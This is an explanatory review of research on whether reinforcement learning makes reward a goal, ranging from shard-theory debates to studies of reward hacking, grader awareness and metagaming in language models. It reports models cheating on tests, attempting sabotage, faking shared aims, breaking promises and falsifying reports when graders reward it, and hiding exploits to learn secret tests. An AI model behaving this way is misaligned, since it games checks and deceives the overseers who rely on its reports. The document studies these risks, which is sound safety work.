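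The example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, from which it has a small probability of escaping at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay for any number of steps or move on to the goal, which has a large reward $M$. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

Suppose $M$ is 100 and the chance of escape is 1%. A full trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the trainers mistakenly set the reward for the intermediate state to 5 instead of −1. Under this reward, a full trip earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step forever. The best policy under the mistaken reward is to stay there, where the true reward is −1 per step. Any mistaken reward above about 1, only a hundredth of the reward for the goal,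 would have the same effect.

Marklund and colleagues think an environment is vulnerable when its valuable states are hard to revisit and some state on the way to them is easy to revisit but not worth much in itself. They expect such mistakes to be common in rewards learned from human choices. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy. If people compare single steps by where they will lead, but a standard algorithm assumes that people care only about the steps themselves, the learned reward measures each step's future prospects instead of its immediate value.

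An agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward did something similar. To finish the level, it had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but its reward for climbing was high, so it stayed at the top of the ladder. In Turner's plan, a robot could get stuck standing beside a diamond in the same way. Standing there is easy to keep doing, and the trainers reward it because they hope it will lead to a robot that makes more diamonds.

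These results are about the best policy for a given reward, and Turner rejects asking what an agent would do if it maximised its reward function. A robot trained by policy gradient may never find that policy, but it can easily discover staying put, as the ladder example shows. A system can also come to pursue a means as an end even when its reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, and sometimes wasted the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

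### Several goals in one policy

Pope accepted that labelling mistakes would produce a concept shaped by those mistakes, but he thought the robot would end up with both that concept and "diamond", as part of a large ensemble of slightly different ideas of what a diamond is. Such a robot would prefer some diamonds to others. For example, it might prefer cut and polished stones to rough ones, because its trainers think of diamonds as jewellery.

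A 2023 study led by Turner supports this picture. It examined a network that controlled a mouse and had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. Before seeing how the network behaved when the cheese was elsewhere, Turner predicted that it would sometimes go for the cheese and sometimes for the top right corner. It did both, depending on distances such as how far the cheese was from the corner and from the point where the mouse had to choose a path. The researchers suggested that several simple influences were competing and that their strengths varied with the situation.

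A critic replied that one goal could explain the same behaviour. The researchers had themselves suggested a candidate, in which the mouse values being near the corner, gets a fixed bonus for touching the cheese, cares less about later rewards and doesn't know that the cheese ends the game. They doubted that this would fit the details but thought it deserved a fair test. Turner's stronger argument was that "it learned some goal that fits" is almost useless for predicting what the mouse will do next, because countless goals fit the training data and most of them involve neither cheese nor corners.

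Different parts of one system can also learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent had one network that chose actions and another that estimated how valuable each situation was. Langosco and colleagues found that the second network gave high values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, and that the coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials, moving away from the spot that the second network valued most.

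These small networks, like the mixed preferences in Brown and Young's mazes, make it hard to believe that the best-matching concept always eliminates the others, but they don't show whether any share the others keep is worth anything.

### Bargaining among imperfect values

Turner thought that the more varied the robot's values were, the more likely it was that at least one of them was what he wanted. He expected a capable system to compromise among its values, giving each one above some minimum strength influence roughly in proportion to its strength. He said he would much rather be certain of getting 10% of the reachable universe than have a 20% chance of getting all of it.

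Wentworth could imagine this working if every shard were intelligent and could veto plans, because no plan could then leave the intended shard worse off. He wasn't very confident in that story, and Turner didn't expect vetoes either. Wentworth argued that even with vetoes, at least one shard would have to exactly match the trainers' intention. If every shard is imperfect, some plans will probably satisfy them all while achieving nothing the trainers wanted.

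All of the robot's values are more likely to overrate the same plan if their errors are correlated. Suppose the robot has ten values, each of which overrates one plan in a hundred. If the errors are independent, all ten overrate only one plan in $10^{20}$. If all ten rely on the same camera image, they might all overrate the same one plan in a hundred. Wentworth expected the errors to be closer to correlated than independent, because the conditions that break one proxy tend to break others too.

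Turner replied that a system doesn't search for plans that fool its own values. He imagined a robot whose diamond detector also responds strongly to diamond-shaped colonies of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. A robot that understands this can foresee that growing the bacteria would produce no diamonds, so its desire for diamonds gives it no reason to consider the plan. This argument is plausible when the robot knows about the flaw and regards it as a flaw. It helps less when the robot cares about something slightly different than its designers intended, because then the robot wants to carry out the unwanted plan.

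### Soares's objection

Soares doubted that the robot would acquire a diamond-shard. Even if it did, he argued, the best way to satisfy all the near-misses he expected it to value would probably be to fill the universe with something other than diamond. Turner asked in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* why a strong diamond-shard wouldn't oppose a plan that leads to no diamonds.

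A small calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose the robot gives a weight of 0.3 to diamonds and 0.7 to glittering things, diamonds included, and that glass costs half as much to make as diamond. If it spends a fraction $x$ of its resources on diamonds, it gets $x$ diamonds and $2 - x$ glittering things. When it values every additional object equally, the total is

$$0.3x + 0.7(2-x) = 1.4 - 0.4x,$$

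which is highest at $x = 0$. The robot makes only glass, although it sincerely cares about diamonds. Now suppose that each additional object matters less than the one before, so that the robot maximises $0.3\ln x + 0.7\ln(2-x)$. The best choice is then $x = 0.6$, and most of its resources go into diamonds.

The weights are the same in both cases. Soares is right if the robot's values add up without diminishing returns, because the robot then puts everything into the substitute that takes the fewest resources to produce. Turner is right if returns diminish or if each value gets a share of the resources. He expected the values to share resources, with gains from trade. For example, one kind of comet might be better for making staples and another for making diamonds, so a robot that wanted both could use each comet for the product it suits.

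Soares also doubted that the original weights would survive once the robot reflected on its values. For example, people often enjoy mocking their opponents while feeling slightly uneasy about it, and the stronger feeling isn't necessarily the one they keep after thinking it over. Turner agreed that some values lose out in this way, but he thought it happens mainly when they directly conflict with other powerful values, whereas diamonds and staples only compete for materials.

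One commenter expected reflection to favour the few values most closely tied to the robot's planning, such as curiosity or a desire for power. The others would become like a craving for ice cream, which a person has to plan around but doesn't regard as important. On this view, a diamond-shard with half the total influence could still lose if it acts mostly as a reflex when a diamond is in sight. Another commenter suggested rewarding the robot when it reflects on its values and concludes in favour of diamonds. That would strengthen the diamond-shard during reflection, but it would also reward a robot that had merely learned which conclusion its trainers like.

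Commenters in the same thread used human reproduction as a test case. Evolution left people with separate drives for sex, for protecting their children and for much else. One commenter pointed out that people haven't stopped having children as they became cleverer and more powerful. Another answered that birth rates tend to be lower where education and incomes are higher, that contraception separates sex from reproduction, and that fertility below replacement eventually leads to no descendants if it continues. Both are right so far, since people still want children but increasingly spend their resources on the other things evolution left them wanting.

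## Does reward become a goal in language models that already know the concept?

Turner's robot could recognise a diamond before its first reward, but it had no concept of anyone labelling its behaviour. Much of the debate in 2022 assumed something similar. A language model, however, can already represent a reward, a test and a grader (the person or program that scores its answers) before reward training begins. It learns these concepts by predicting text that includes textbooks on reinforcement learning, programmers' complaints about failing tests and advice on pleasing examiners.

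In the formula for a single choice, the concept "the grader will accept this" can therefore be active from the first episode. How quickly it comes to influence the model's actions is still open, and depends on how often the model thinks about its grader while it works and how much more reward it gets when it does. Ngo's argument that reward is a hard goal to learn is somewhat weaker here, because the model no longer has to work out the concept from its rewards.

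### What would count as wanting reward

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, as when a coding model writes the expected answer into its program to pass a faulty test. In January 2026, Mallen argued in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* that using a fixed trick like this is different from seeking reward on the current episode. A reward-seeker that found a bug letting it overwrite the number used to update its weights would use the bug even if the tests failed and the recorded score stayed low.

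Mallen also describes a system that cares only about how strongly training will reinforce its current action. In a basic policy gradient, this depends on the return, which adds up the rewards from that action onwards and discounts later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Developers usually give a language model one reward at the end of an episode, and then wanting reward on the episode leads to the same behaviour as wanting return on the current action. The two motives can lead to different behaviour when rewards arrive along the way. Suppose the model has already received 5 for its first step, and on its third step it can either earn 2 more or give up the 2 to stop someone revoking the 5. A model that wants reward on the episode protects the 5, while one that wants return on its current action takes the 2, because the return on that action, $G_3$, doesn't include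 the earlier reward.

Besides these motives and the wish for influence after deployment, there are vaguer ones, such as wanting to do well on the task in some general sense or wanting to avoid oversight. The vaguer motives are hard to tell apart from reward-seeking when the grader checks only whether the work looks finished.

Confessions also don't settle whether a model seeks reward. Mallen defines an episode as all the actions that share a reward. If developers ask a model to confess to cheating and reward the confession separately, the confession belongs to a new episode. A reward-seeker then has no reason to protect its reward from the earlier episode, so it may cheat and then admit it.

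### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a small mathematical model to ask when reward-seeking reasoning would take over during training. In a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, the system reasons about getting reward and earns $s$ on average. In the others it relies on habits suited to that task and earns $l$. Its average reward is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l.$$

All three quantities are sigmoids of underlying numbers that training can adjust, so that $p=\sigma(z)$, $s=\sigma(x)$ and $l=\sigma(y)$. Following the gradient of $R$ gives

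$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha_z\,p(1-p)(s-l), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_x\,p\,s(1-s), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha_y\,(1-p)\,l(1-l).$$

The equation for $z$ is the single-choice formula again, with $s-l$ as the reward difference. In the other two equations, the system gets better at each way of working in proportion to how often it works that way. The constants $\alpha$, which the essay calls learnabilities, set how fast each quantity can change.

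Suppose that reward-seeking reasoning occurs in 1 attempt in 1,000 and earns 0.9, while the habits earn 0.5, and set every learnability to 1. Reward-seeking is too rare to improve much, so $s$ stays near 0.9 while the habits catch up. For small $p$, the equation for $z$ becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx \alpha_z\,p^2(s-l),$$

which means that $1/p$ falls at the rate $\alpha_z(s-l)$. Added up over the time the habits need to go from 0.5 to 0.9, the gap $s-l$ comes to about 1.76. So $1/p$ falls only from 1,000 to about 998, and reward-seeking stays almost exactly as rare as it was, despite earning nearly twice as much at the start.

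Training on many tasks changes this if reward-seeking carries over between tasks. Suppose there are $N$ tasks, and a change in $z$ on one task produces half as large a change on every other, while habits don't transfer. Then $\alpha_z$ is effectively $1 + 0.5(N-1)$, and reward-seeking takes over if $1.76$ times this value is at least the starting value of $1/p$. The table gives the number of tasks required, and its last column repeats the calculation for habits that start at 0.7.

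| Starting share of reward-seeking | Tasks needed if habits start at 0.5 | Tasks needed if habits start at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 110 | about 290 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,100 | about 2,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 11,000 | about 29,000 |

If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, ten times as many tasks are needed, which is the kind of relationship the essay predicts. Its simulations of tasks that differ from one another gave a similar pattern, in which halving the initial reward advantage multiplied the number of tasks needed by about 2.5. But the result depends heavily on what transfers between tasks. If the habits in this example transferred as well as reward-seeking does, adding tasks would make no difference.

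Reward-seeking can also win without an initial advantage if the system improves at it fast enough. One reader of the essay suggested that thinking about reward might lead a system to try more effective strategies, but thought narrower drives might do this just as well. Another objected that the model leaves out the cost of learning a skill, which matters if a reward-seeker has to learn nearly all the same local skills anyway. Many skills that transfer well, such as arithmetic, are also unrelated to seeking reward.

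The essay reports no test of its model against real training. It proposes building small language models in which researchers can set the starting share and the reward advantage, then checking whether reward-seeking grows along the predicted S-shaped curve. A match with that curve alone wouldn't be strong evidence for the essay's model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives an S-shaped law for training that selects among reasoning strategies, but finds that a logarithmic law also fits closely over a limited range. The predicted effect of adding tasks would be a better test because it is more specific to the essay's model.

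### When two motives earn the same reward

*Physics of RL* compares reward-seeking with habits that may earn less. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines cases where the starting mix of behaviors matters more than the reward. A model can either attempt a task honestly and succeed 80% of the time, or use a hack that always works. Under a softmax policy, the update to each option's score is proportional to the option's probability times its advantage.

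Suppose the model initially fails 90% of the time, makes an honest attempt 9% of the time and hacks 1% of the time. If the rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1 respectively, the average reward is 0.082. The update for honest attempts is $0.09 \times 0.718 \approx 0.065$, and for hacking it is $0.01 \times 0.918 \approx 0.009$. The update for honest attempts is about seven times as large, even though hacking has a higher reward.

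This doesn't last, because once the failures have disappeared and the model is honest 95% of the time, the average reward is 0.81. Honest attempts now earn slightly less than average, so their score falls by 0.0095 while the score for hacking rises by the same amount. With exact gradients, hacking always replaces honest attempts eventually. With few samples, a hack sampled early by chance can make this happen much sooner, and a run that stops early may end before it happens.

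When two motives, such as wanting to help the user and wanting a high score, lead to the same rewarded actions, the reward favours neither. Geodesic proves, for exact gradients in a very simple policy, that whichever motive starts out more common keeps increasing its lead as long as some worse option remains. A model that begins reward training with a strong tendency to help could therefore end up with an even stronger one, though Geodesic stresses that the toy models don't show that language models behave this way.

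### Learning to hack

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat and then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in situations unlike its training, for example by attempting sabotage and pretending to share its developers' aims.

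The model may have learned to seek the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task, but that doesn't explain the sabotage very well, since nobody was rewarding it. Another explanation is that the model had learned that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. This fits the finding that when the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack but the other bad behaviour went away. The rewarded trick was the same, so its reward can't have determined the wider motive by itself. The experiment is good evidence that hacking can generalise in dangerous ways, but much weaker evidence that the model wanted reward.

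Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found that a model can learn to hack without its trainers ever rewarding a hack by mistake. They asked a model to solve coding problems under instructions that encouraged hacking, kept only the solutions that didn't hack, and trained the model on those solutions with the instructions removed. Training made the model more likely to hack, although every final answer in the training data was honest. This could happen even when the training and test problems came from the same distribution.

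The dataset contained only 146 examples. Azarbal checked many by hand and removed two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed. The likely cause is the reasoning before the answers, which the model had written under instructions that encouraged cheating. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports that half of these passages mention a test case, 32% state an intention to pass the tests, and 20% point out that one of the tests is wrong. But when Azarbal sampled ten, seven seemed fine, one was borderline, and two were as suspicious as her published examples.

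One commenter suggested that the model already had strong priors about its final answers but weaker ones about how to reason, so training mostly changed the reasoning. This supports Turner's view that training strengthens whatever was active when the model produced a good answer. Wentworth's mechanism requires mistakes in the labels, and there were none here.

The model may have learned only a habit of thinking about tests, and the experiment gives no evidence that being rewarded for passing them became a goal. The training also copied selected answers instead of using a policy gradient. Reward training would reinforce such reasoning more weakly if the model produced it on its own, because an honest answer earns full reward regardless of the reasoning behind it.

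### Reasoning about graders during training

If reward-seeking grows during training, models should think about their graders more and more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for this in a stretch of reward training that OpenAI used to develop its o3 model, before any safety training. They define "metagaming" as reasoning about how a task is scored or overseen when this isn't part of the task. Metagaming became more common over this training, in tests of alignment and ability as well as in games.

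This isn't yet evidence of a motive. A student who wonders what the examiner wants may be trying to understand an ambiguous question. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe metagaming as broadly useful and not harmful in itself. The critical essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* examines their transcripts, including one in which o3 answers a question from a test of situational awareness. Asking a model about its own situation encourages it to think about tests, so such a transcript is weak evidence of what the model wants. The discussion also includes the claim that observed cases of successful hacking remained very rare over the same stretch of training.

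How often models reason in this way depends heavily on where researchers look. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two o3 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) on tasks designed to bring out reasoning about graders. The checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of cases. In one test, the user asked for an odd number, but a block of technical data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint gave an even number. By contrast, according to a figure quoted in a forum discussion, confirmed metagaming occurred in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

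Models can also think about graders without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. If 5% were the starting share of reward-seeking in the toy model above, reward-seeking would take over within a few dozen tasks. But a model can be aware of a grader without acting for its approval, so the true starting share could be much lower.

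Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5 come closer to showing an influence on behaviour. The model internally represented environments that were easier to hack differently from harder ones. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unexpressed reasoning about graders. When the researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, the model acted differently and earned less reward. The representation evidently influenced its behaviour, but the model might have used it as a conscientious student uses a marking scheme, and such a student would also lose marks without it.

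Outside evaluators have mostly measured behaviour. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent set-up. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. This shows that it actively searched for information about scoring rather than just copying a familiar trick. But a model whose goal is to pass the tests would search in the same way as one whose goal is reward.

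### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change what the model thinks its grader wants and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Simply telling the model what the grader wants doesn't work well, because it may recognise the test. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

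They instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and news articles. In one version of this fictional world, OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other version, the preferences are reversed. The documents never show an AI following either preference. If $R$ is the share of programs with single quotation marks, the measure of how far the model favours the grader is

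$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants single}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants double}),$$

where $\operatorname{logit} R$ is the log-odds of $R$. Setting the two authorities against each other matters. If the documents described only the grader, a model that wanted to please its developers might assume that they shared the grader's taste.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from o3's reward training. They used three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law), for a total of 36 altered models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the shift toward the grader doesn't just reflect later checkpoints being more influenced by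 the documents in general. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and results were mixed in the other two.

The same method gave a more worrying result when the choice concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference in log-odds |
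|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Changing the grader's preference roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the large effect came from learning that the grader valued honesty. Its honesty therefore depended on what it predicted would earn a good score. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

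A habit that happens to earn reward can't easily explain this, because a fixed habit wouldn't reverse when the model learns something new about its grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by editing test files. On short Python tasks, one of them, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, followed the grader's preference between two ways of writing lists much more closely than the original model did. The gap between the two versions of the fictional world was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For the other model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents didn't mention editing test files, so a narrow habit of editing them shouldn't have affected how the models wrote lists.

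This is the best evidence so far that a belief about what earns reward can steer a language model's actions, and that reward training can strengthen the connection. It doesn't show that reward is the model's final goal. Højmark and colleagues also count a system as a reward-seeker if it pleases its grader to protect some other goal. The method also can't rule out a model that takes the grader's standards as the definition of the task and tries to do that task well. Such a model would break the same promises but would be less likely to seize control of its reward.

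The method has other weaknesses. It needed a lot of adjustment to work, and it failed to identify the intended authority on three of four task sets for a model trained to please users. Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence for growth comes from a single training run that took place before safety training. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released version of o3 scored lower than the earlier checkpoints, and commenters thought safety training was the likely reason. Safety training might have removed the tendency or only hidden it in situations that resemble a safety test.

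Mallen has proposed an "honest test" for something closer to the classic reward-seeker. Developers would give a model real control over its own training in a sealed environment, truthfully tell it that it had this control, and see whether it set its reward to the maximum. Unlike a model that only wants its code to pass tests, a reward-seeker would have a strong reason to do this, but it might not believe what it was told. Training models to behave well in such tests might produce reward-seekers that never believe the developers.

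### When nothing is checking the work

In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to seeking reward or something closely related. He worries about research that looks careful wherever someone might check it and is sloppy everywhere else. He also says this could happen without such a motive, because models may have had too little useful feedback to be good at work that is hard to check, or may not try very hard at it.

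It is unclear what a reward-seeker would do when no reward is on offer. It might behave as though it were still in training, since it can rarely be sure that it isn't. It might also guess what a sensible grader would have rewarded and behave quite well. Or, as Mallen fears, it might reflect on its aims and adopt a more ambitious one, which could spread to other copies through shared memory.

Alternatively, training might never produce a clear desire for reward. Some reinforcement-learning systems choose actions with a learned value function. In a discussion of David Silver and Richard Sutton's proposal for AI that learns continually from experience, a commenter told Byrnes that such a function would probably learn a complex proxy for reward. The proxy would work in familiar situations and give bizarre results far outside them.

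Byrnes disagreed. He thought the commenter was generalising from methods that don't work very well, including training language models on human ratings. A system that keeps exploring and learning usually corrects such errors. If its value function overrates a plan, it tries the plan, receives a disappointing reward and lowers its estimate. People 100,000 years ago had no experience of ice cream, video games or fentanyl, but their descendants found all three, and each strongly activates the reward circuits that evolution gave them. Byrnes therefore expected powerful learners to discover unlikely ways of getting reward, much as a chess program learns that it is sometimes right to sacrifice its queen.

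Byrnes made exceptions for actions that can't be undone, such as a system editing its own reward function, and for situations the system deliberately avoids. The commenter replied that the human examples weren't strange enough. Human reward circuits respond to ice cream, but they may not respond to whether a mind running on a computer deserves moral concern, so experience wouldn't correct a bad answer. Byrnes thought they might, because merely believing that something is suffering can move people.

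His argument from self-correction applies less well to a language model whose weights stay fixed after release. If such a model has learned a strange proxy for its grader's approval, disappointing results don't change that proxy. The mistake remains until the developers notice it and retrain the model, which again relies on a grader to recognise the mistake.
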